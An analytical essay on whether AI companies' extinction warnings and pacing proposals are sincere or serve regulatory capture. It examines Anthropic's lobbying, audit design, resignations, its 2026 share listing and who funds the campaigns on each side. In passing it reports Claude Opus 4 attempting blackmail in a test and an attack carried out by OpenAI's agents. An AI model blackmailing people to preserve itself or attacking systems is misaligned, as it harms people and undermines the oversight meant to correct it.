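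Defenders of the proposals also point to supporters who have nothing to sell, such as Sanders, Casar and the teachers' union. Their support is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the concern, but it doesn't show that the companies won't profit from it, because the bootleggers in Yandle's theory also have honest allies.

The details of a company's requests are a better guide to its motives. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would push for the versions of a rule that hurt rivals most and itself least.

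| Choice in the law | What a company seeking protection would want | What Anthropic has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Everyone, including start-ups | Only the largest developers of advanced models |
| State laws | A weak federal law that replaces them | A federal minimum that states may exceed in most areas |
| Lawsuits | Immunity for companies that obey the rules | No immunity |
| Who chooses the evaluators | The company | The company hires one under the June framework; the government tests models, or approves the testers, under the November outline |

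Most of the table counts against the simple accusation. The last row is mixed, and the table records only what Anthropic has said in public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI complained that Anthropic's lobbying supported a much weaker bill. Sacks made a similar complaint after the November essay, asking whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists were pushing for, and called the regulatory capture obvious. But a bill that lets the government step in only when catastrophe is imminent would put little burden on a start-up. If Bullock has described the bill correctly, it is evidence of the kind of capture in which a company seeks weak rules for itself, as happened with lax inspections on oil rigs.

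The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means helping to decide which problems governments discuss. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* reports 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about AI policy. The researchers chose articles published around four major political events, when lobbying is likely to be heaviest, so the count doesn't measure how common capture is.

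Even a company that clearly benefits from a rule may not have supported it for that reason. DuPont made chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, and for years it resisted limits on them. In the late 1980s it came to support an international phase-out, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Its motives were probably mixed, but the damage was real and the treaty restricting the gases worked. Rejecting the treaty because DuPont would profit from it would have been a serious mistake.

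A company's reasons for supporting a rule are hard to discover, partly because its employees may not know them. Someone at Anthropic who sincerely wants audits will still tend to imagine the kind that Anthropic already does. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect company secrets. Those details are reasonable to clarify, but a company could also weaken an audit most by influencing them.

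### Rules that assume the worst

Legislators can avoid having to judge anyone's motives by writing rules that would be hard to exploit even if every company were trying. Several designs would help:

- **Charge by revenue.** Suppose five companies with $150 billion in combined revenue each need a $20 million audit. A levy of about 0.067 per cent would pay for all five. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $400,000 instead of $20 million, and there would be no sudden jump in cost at the threshold. The Illinois law provides for proportional fees from large developers to cover the cost of running it.
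- **Let an agency assign and pay the evaluators.** They should earn enough to stay in the job, and should have to wait a year or two before working for a company they have examined.
- **Make access a legal duty,** so that a company can't shut out an evaluator who criticises it.
- **Set deadlines for the reviewers.** If the agency misses one, it should have to justify each further week of delay in public. Automatic approval would be faster, but it would reward companies for swamping the agency with paperwork.
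- **Limit any antitrust waiver to safety.** A government lawyer could attend the meetings and publish a record of them, and prices, customers and release plans should be off limits unless the law itself requires a delay.
- **Review the thresholds every year.** Anthropic's June framework includes this, and The Decoder reports that it would eventually replace limits on computing power with limits based on what a model can do.

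Good experimental evidence supports changing how auditors are chosen and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The same conflict of interest arises when AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the change might have a smaller effect in AI because judging a model is harder than measuring smoke.

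Sacks's other conditions were that Hassabis's standards body should give seats to start-ups and open-source developers, deal only with catastrophic risks, be voluntary at first, and replace a government agency instead of adding to one. Seats for small companies would make it harder for the giants to write rules against them, but would help the public much less, because large and small developers may all prefer a lenient regulator. The body would also need members from outside the industry, and the government would need enough technical staff of its own to notice when the companies were wrong.

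## Do the proponents believe their own warnings?

A well-written rule works whether or not the companies that asked for it are sincere. But sincerity matters when judging the warnings about AI, because many of them are testimony, and a warning from someone who doesn't believe it is hardly evidence. Nobody can directly observe what Amodei believes, but outsiders can check whether the people giving the warnings have behaved as they would if they were only trying to sell AI.

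If the warnings were a sales tactic, we would expect proponents to have started making them only once there was something to sell. We would also expect people with nothing to sell to rarely agree, and proponents to lose very little by speaking out. The newsletter writer Scott Alexander (2026) used roughly this test in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and concluded that all the stories of a plot were "clearly false". He is not neutral, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may end in disaster, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of his examples. His evidence is mostly good, but some of it supports less than he claims.

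### Old fears and new companies

On 27 October 2013 Amodei debated the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky and others. The 62-page record of the debate is Alexander's best evidence that the proponents believe their own warnings, because nobody could have written it to help sell Claude. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

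Alexander says the company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The 2013 debate only partly supports this, because it shows that Amodei took the danger seriously but not that he wanted governments or companies to slow AI down. His support for pacing is recent, and even now he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

Amodei was interested in getting rivals to cooperate before he supported pacing. In July 2017, when he worked on safety at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be brought to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Alexander quotes Hedley's later account in the *New Yorker*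 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. The podcast is better evidence than Hedley's account, which is one participant's memory of an office argument nine years earlier. But both suggest that Amodei was pressing for cooperation when it was of no obvious use to his employer.

In February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

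These dates show that neither man invented the danger to promote a product he already had, though either could still have used an old fear for a new purpose. Anyone who thought in 2013 that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity also had reason to think it could make someone very rich, so the worry and the business may both have come from the belief that AI could become very powerful.

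Some opponents of restriction pass the same test. In 2015 Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur and teacher, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He already had a commercial interest then, since he worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. But he has held this opinion for over a decade, so he probably believes it.

### Do outsiders share the fear?

Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He relies partly on the AI Impacts survey, in which about half the respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. He also names Hinton and Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared computing's highest prize in 2018 for their work on deep learning.

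Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak more freely, so Bengio is the better example. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, says he isn't worried. Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, but a reader who discounts LeCun's reassurance for that reason has to discount Amodei's warnings too.

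Alexander's list of worried people can't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because that would require comparing how common the fear is inside and outside the companies. But the charge that companies made up the danger requires concern to be rare among outsiders, and the hundreds of publishing researchers who share the concern are enough to refute it. The companies could still be profiting from a fear that other people hold honestly, as Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Baptists.

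### What it cost to leave

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him about $2 million in shares. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares people had already earned, so he may never have lost the money. He didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence that he meant what he said.

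Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview for Axios, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six.

Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but Mills gives no figure. Anyone who resigns loses the shares they would have earned by staying, so Coxon's timing cost him the batch due two months later. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic had promised him $8 million in shares, earned evenly over four years, waiting two months would have brought him an eighth of them, worth $1 million.

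He also gained a lot of attention. His post had over 115 million views within about a day, and Wilcox (2026) points out in a hostile column for *The Blaze* that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him the next day. He still owns OpenAI shares, so he kept a financial interest in AI. But someone who wanted only attention could have waited eight weeks and had more money as well.

Coxon's account is better evidence of his own fears than of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. This is much milder than his post, and someone trying to damage the company would have had no reason to make that concession.

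Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his announcement in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* and also argues that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure. If the companies wanted to spread the fear as marketing, he says, they would encourage that talk.

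This argument is only partly convincing. A marketing department might well want to be the only one describing the danger. Anthropic also did not silence Evan Hubinger, who replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). His reply was unusual because he was criticising his own employer's readiness while still leading part of its safety work. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) obscures this by wrongly describing him as an OpenAI data scientist.

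### Why people signed the 2023 letter

Few people have asked ordinary signatories of open letters why they signed. Struckman and Kupiec did so in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a project for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Soon after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, they emailed its first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in interviews and the others mainly through short online forms.

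Hardly any of these signatories signed the letter in the hope of getting the pause it called for. Several thought a pause was unrealistic, and some thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed despite disagreeing with almost every line, and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

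But everyone who replied thought that AI development was moving too fast. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful. Others were trying to reach regulators or the public. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, criminals, environmental damage, and too much power in too few hands.

The sample was small, and the people who agreed to talk may have thought more carefully than other signatories about why they signed. The interviewees also approved how the paper presented them, which gave them a chance to remove anything embarrassing. The paper was not peer-reviewed. Max Tegmark, the president of the institute behind the letter, is a professor at MIT, so the MIT signatories may have had social reasons to sign that others lacked.

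Some of these signatories came uncomfortably close to bad faith in the strict sense, because they publicly asked for a pause that they didn't expect and, in some cases, didn't want. But they openly told two students so, and nothing in their answers suggests that they hoped to make money. They signed the letter to object to the speed of AI development in general, and people often use open letters this way. Counting the signatures as thousands of expert votes for a six-month pause, or for the view that AI will kill everyone, is therefore a mistake.

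### Why keep building it?

The most obvious evidence that the company heads don't believe their own warnings is that they keep building what they say might kill everyone. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Most people who thought a factory had even a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would close it.

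The usual defence is that others would build AI anyway, and less carefully. Suppose someone at Anthropic thinks the chance of extinction is 20 per cent if the company carries on and 22 per cent if it closes. These figures are invented, but a person who believed them could be very frightened and still work there without hypocrisy. But the defence depends entirely on that two-point difference, which nobody can measure. If Anthropic's success makes its rivals hurry, the risk could easily be higher if the company carries on.

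People who accept the danger disagree about this defence. Alexander has argued against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, and careful companies and their worried employees have dropped out, he expects the remaining developers to do worse. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" not to. Both men are plainly sincere, but only Mowshowitz thinks the builders should stop, so a developer who keeps building may also believe in the danger.

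Anthropic's broken promise is harder to explain. The company had said it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone does little good if its rivals carry on. But that was already true when Anthropic promised to pause, and such a promise matters only when keeping it would hurt. Either the company had not thought enough about competition, or the promise became too hard to keep. Anthropic could believe its own warnings in either case, and a company that wanted only to look careful might have kept the pledge and quietly found reasons never to apply it. The change is strong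 evidence that outsiders shouldn't rely on Anthropic's voluntary commitments, but much weaker evidence that Amodei is lying about the danger.

Anthropic also seems willing to sometimes give up money and official favour for a stated principle. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the president told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later named the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute was over what governments may do with AI, though, so it is weak evidence of whether the company believes AI could kill everyone.

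### The share listing

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and then fell to around $99. At the offer price, Amodei and his six co-founders together owned shares worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 1 per cent change from that price would raise or lower the value of their shares by about $1.5 billion.

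The sale was not mainly a way for insiders to cash in, although the timing looks bad. The company sold about 956 million new shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million, worth roughly $2 billion. The founders' fortunes still depend mostly on the shares' later value, so a short burst of excitement in November would not have helped them much.

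Anthropic's plans for the money are harder to reconcile with its warnings. The Korea Times puts the company's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. (An S-1 is the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.) As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had cited AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

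Anthropic's statements about pacing also changed. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as necessary and not to bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was more than the filing had led investors to expect, and a company interested only in its share price would have had little reason to surprise its new shareholders that way, though a cynic could point out that the announcement came after they had paid.

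### Is the danger an advertisement?

Ng described several incentives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch. A technology that could destroy the world sounds valuable to investors. Frightening claims are cheap publicity, and they let a company present its own product as the safe one. They may also bring business to people who help companies comply with new rules. Ng thinks some people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more extreme to stay consistent with what they said before.

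Most of the people in Ng's last example would believe their own warnings, since he is describing how honest people become too alarmed. This may partly explain why the warnings grew louder in 2026, although the Hugging Face attack would have had that effect too. Wanting to be consistent could equally keep sceptics from revising their view after the evidence had changed. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about policies.

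Salon makes the advertising charge more directly, and its best example is Altman. In the summer of 2026, he warned energy companies that AI could be used to attack the power grid while also pitching OpenAI's products to them. This was ordinary salesmanship, since he was selling to people he had just frightened. The July attack shows that the threat is real, but the companies still had good reason to seek independent advice.

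Warnings about extinction are much less useful for selling AI products than warnings about hackers. A power company that fears hackers may buy better defences, but a company that fears the end of humanity has nothing to buy. Warnings about extinction might still attract investors, whom AI companies need, according to Salon, because none of them has found a way to make a profit. That was out of date for at least Anthropic, which brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

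The share listing offers a partial test, because a prospectus is where a company tries hardest to appeal to investors. If talk of extinction were good advertising, Anthropic should have emphasized it there. Its filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but among the legal warnings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic treated the subject briefly, played the danger down considerably and tried to sound like a normal company. This is only one reader's judgment, and he believes in the danger himself and wanted the filing to say more, but what he describes is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts.

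The length of the warnings is poor evidence for either side. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, over four times as many as Meta used. But companies list every risk they can think of because doing so protects them if shareholders sue. An executive who privately thought extinction was nonsense might still list it as a risk on a lawyer's advice.

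Critics also disagree about which behaviour would count as advertising. Wilcox notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of an extreme test, and he treats this as an embarrassment for the company. Anthropic published that result itself, and someone who favours the advertising theory would call it a boast about how clever the model is. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the calls for pacing come from a wish to slow the industry's enormous spending. Critics shouldn't pick whichever motive suits the latest announcement, though a company could conceivably want both more investment and less spending.

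### Does it distract from present harms?

An October 2026 essay in Prospect, a British magazine, says the industry has set the terms of the debate. In this view, technology companies present their founders as geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for ordinary people to understand, and journalists go along with it. The linguist Emily Bender complains that critics end up in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warns that rules built around an imagined future would neglect the technology that already exists. The essay lists harms from existing technology, including stolen creative work, energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs.

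This can be a good criticism of the news coverage without being a charge of bad faith. The essay even suggests that the companies have come to believe their own myth. Its writer says the real counter-argument is about how the danger is framed, not how probable it is. That leaves open whether the danger is real. If it is real and worse than the present harms, warning people about it would be worth distracting them from those harms.

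Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from the press as they did the other sceptical arguments. On their account, talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies turn the discussion towards future risks;
- politicians write laws about AI that does not yet exist.

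If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

Their answer to the claim about investment is persuasive. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk about extinction. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Their answer about executives is less convincing. They point out that academics, politicians and others also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but a few executives could still have more influence than hundreds of professors.

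*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

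This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both at once. But a few headlines in a survey differ from months of news coverage, and critics like Stilgoe worry mainly about what governments do. Legislatures have limited time, so a committee that spends the autumn on superintelligence may not get to facial recognition until spring, whatever the public thinks. No experiment has tested whether this kind of delay happens.

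To prove bad faith, a critic would have to show that someone intended the warnings to distract from other problems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has suggested this, calling the talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Amodei's conduct doesn't fit her suggestion very well. His listing-day message named misuse and economic disruption alongside loss of control, and someone using extinction to draw attention away from lost jobs would not mention economic disruption. Her suggestion also doesn't fit the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, most of whom cared more about present harms than about extinction.

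### What each group probably believes

The charge of commercial motive does not fit independent scientists such as Bengio, or Kokotajlo and Coxon, who risked or gave up real money. They may enjoy the attention and may be wrong, but there is no good reason to think they are pretending.

Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and kept their jobs gave up much less than those who resigned. At Anthropic, signing can't have taken much courage, since more than 500 colleagues and the chief executive signed too. It was a bigger step at Google, where hardly anyone signed. Probably nearly all of them meant it, but a signature is weaker evidence of that than a resignation.

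A politician's usual motive is votes. According to Mowshowitz, nearly eight in ten Americans in one poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development, so a candidate could now support restrictions without believing the warnings about extinction. Mowshowitz also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's book convinced Casar before the subject became popular, which makes this suspicion less plausible in his case. It is more reasonable to suspect politicians who took up the issue in the autumn.

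Even some hostile critics accept that the proponents are sincere. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses them of wanting to become permanent gatekeepers and says Anthropic's version of the message helps hype its listing, but it grants that most of them believe what they say about the risk.

The company heads probably believe their warnings too, but they have other beliefs as well. Amodei thinks that AI is very dangerous, and also that the world is safer if Anthropic builds it. He held the first belief before he had anything to gain from it, but the second is worth a fortune to him, and he could hardly run the company without it. If motivated reasoning is at work, it is more likely to be in the second belief. He could be honest about the danger and still have persuaded himself that the right response is the one that makes him rich.

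A company can become overconfident in this way even if no individual in it reasons badly. Suppose 30 of 100 employees decide that building frontier AI is indefensible, and 20 of them resign. Of the remaining 80, 10 object, so the share of objectors has fallen from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Each resignation like Coxon's makes the people who stay look more united. Their agreement that the company should carry on is therefore poor evidence that it should.

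Optimists who work for AI companies or invest in them face the same pressures. An investor who thought the danger was serious might have put the money elsewhere, so the remaining investors tend to be sincerely unworried.

### What would prove a deception?

The tobacco industry is the standard example of deliberate deception. Leaks and lawsuits exposed internal papers in which company scientists and executives accepted that smoking caused cancer, while the companies publicly denied that anyone had proved it. The papers were convincing because they recorded what people said when they thought no outsider would read it.

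Strong evidence that Amodei is insincere would be a private message in which he put the chance of extinction at one in a million while telling the public it was at least one in ten. An instruction to make a safety test look more frightening before a share sale, or a decision to suppress reassuring results, would also be enough. Living well, owning shares or continuing to build AI would not be, because a sincere person could do all three.

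If the warnings were insincere, former employees would be the most likely people to reveal it, but so far they have indicated that the warnings are sincere. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and that this "is not a marketing stunt". If 40 people who knew of a deception had left, and each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them would is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. That doesn't rule out a deception, especially as some leavers sign agreements not to criticise their old employers, and a secret known to only three executives would be much less likely to come out. But the more people who supposedly knew, the more surprising it is that nobody has described it.

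A company could also deceive investors by telling them the danger is smaller than its own staff believe. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down the danger in its filing, internal estimates would show whether this was ordinary legal caution or deception. Opponents of restriction should meet the same standard. An investor who called the danger a hoax in public but warned his partners about it in private would be as deceptive as a chief executive who invented it.

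## Who organises and pays for the campaigns on each side?

Some critics look for deception in how the safety movement is organised. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, said it had evidence of a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors provide much of the money for work on AI risk.

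Organised advocacy is common. Charities, trade unions and oil companies all hire publicists, fund sympathetic research and time their announcements. A campaign becomes suspicious when the people behind it hide their involvement, say things they know to be false, or pay others to express opinions. The same test applies to the campaign against restrictions, which also has organisers and rich donors.

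### The Stanford Review's chain of links

The newspaper's story begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Two AI bills reached Congress on 23 July, and the employees published their letter on 28 July. METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack on 26 August, Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. The newspaper then links people involved in these events to effective altruism.

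| Link | Basis | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, gave the employees' letter "organizational support" | Open acknowledgement | Influence on the letter |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute give Encode money | Encode's published list of supporters | Possible influence |
| Anthropic ranks first or second among the campaign contributors of the two congressmen behind the July bills | Lists of contributors | Possible influence |
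| Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, have worked with groups that the newspaper links to the movement | Their careers | Acquaintance and shared interests |
| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from an Anthropic-backed group | Record of the donation | Shared politics |
| METR and Redwood staff have friends, spouses or former partners in the movement | Personal histories | Acquaintance |
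| The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted | Times of publication | Coxon planned his announcement |
| Effective altruists planned the whole sequence | Inference from the order of events | Nothing by itself |

The support for the letter is the most important link, because the two non-profits did help with it. But they didn't hide this, and more than a thousand employees chose to sign. The Stanford Review also leaves out that Amodei hired Hedley at OpenAI in 2017, a closer tie than any it lists for him. Hedley was already proposing a coalition of AI laboratories then, so he, at least, did not take up the cause because of the July attack.

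The campaign donations have an innocent explanation. The congressmen, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, led the House of Representatives' task force on AI in 2024, so they were obvious choices to write AI bills and to receive support from an AI company's staff. American companies can't give directly to candidates for Congress, so the money must have come from employees or from a political committee. It may still have made the congressmen more willing to listen to Anthropic.

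Some of the other links are wrong or very weak. The newspaper says Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark is its president. It also mentions that Hedley's former employer, Longview Philanthropy, received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. But Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in 2022. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress, and that fits poorly with the idea of a plot to slow technology down.

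Shared friends and employers are also to be expected in a small field. If six in ten people with experience in AI safety had some tie to effective altruism (an invented figure), a group that hired ten of them for their skills alone would end up with about six who had such ties. Finding those six would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the group is following a secret plan. A message setting out the sequence in advance would be much better evidence, because it would be very unlikely to exist without a plan.

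The attack also explains much of the sequence without assuming that anyone coordinated these events. It gave legislators a reason to introduce bills and employees a reason to speak up, and OpenAI itself invited METR and Redwood to investigate.

Money gives donors more influence than friendship does. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article that defends David Sacks's suspicions about Coxon, lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn, the fund's main donor, also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, so he part-owned a company that might gain from rules his grantees support. Legislators should know this when those groups testify. But Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's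 post. Two AI Futures researchers also publicly attacked Amodei's pacing scheme, which is evidence against the idea that Tallinn funds them to help Anthropic.

Safety advocates set out to build a popular movement and discussed it in public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some of them moved from quiet lobbying to protests and hunger strikes. Others thought this was a mistake. Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that popular campaigning would make the policy debate worse.

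Belonging to the same circles doesn't determine anyone's politics either. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly once ran a reading group for LessWrong, the website where many people first took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. He later became one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules.

### Who helped Coxon?

On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the story relied on two unnamed people and one email, in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. Neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

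Also on 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account, he gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said he did so after posting.

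The email is consistent with what he told the Post, since a firm could have offered its help after the post had spread. His answer to Baier, "not at all", is harder to defend. He may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign, but if DEY was already arranging interviews for him, the answer was misleading, and that would be a reason to trust him a little less about his own publicity.

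Pirate Wires also made the more serious claim that DEY had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement (reposted on the forum Free Republic in SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). If so, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But the claim comes from a single unnamed source, and Soares had other reasons to be giving interviews.

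DEY is unlikely to be at the centre of a conspiracy of people who fear extinction, because its clients have included not only Yudkowsky but also Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction is a diversion.

Critics also noticed how quickly other advocates shared the post. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford and Daniel Kokotajlo reposted it within 15 minutes. The group chat may explain this. Early reposts can help a message start to spread, especially from an account with hardly any followers, but a dozen friends can't produce more than 170 million views unless many strangers are interested.

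Townhall adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also invested in Anthropic. The scholarship came four years before Coxon's resignation letter, so it is better evidence that he was interested in long-term risks before he worked at a frontier company than that he was paid to write the letter. Townhall accepts that none of these facts necessarily disproves what he said.

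The same method could make the critics look like a conspiracy. Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, co-founded The Stanford Review as a student, and Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, has worked for Thiel's investment firm. These ties don't show that Thiel planned either publication's articles.

### Who is behind the backlash?

Tyler Johnston made much the same accusation against the other side in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published on 25 September. He concluded that accounts connected with the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had largely generated and spread the attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston belongs to one of the camps himself. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), he works at The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and runs Model Republic, which published his analysis.

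Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Among other things, the accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, and argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack had been around for a while, but each became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

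The groups Johnston names include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a political group that the firm helps to fund. He also names two other anti-regulation groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the podcast All-In, which Sacks co-hosts. But he found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily too. They included Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few left-wingers who think safety fears are industry hype.

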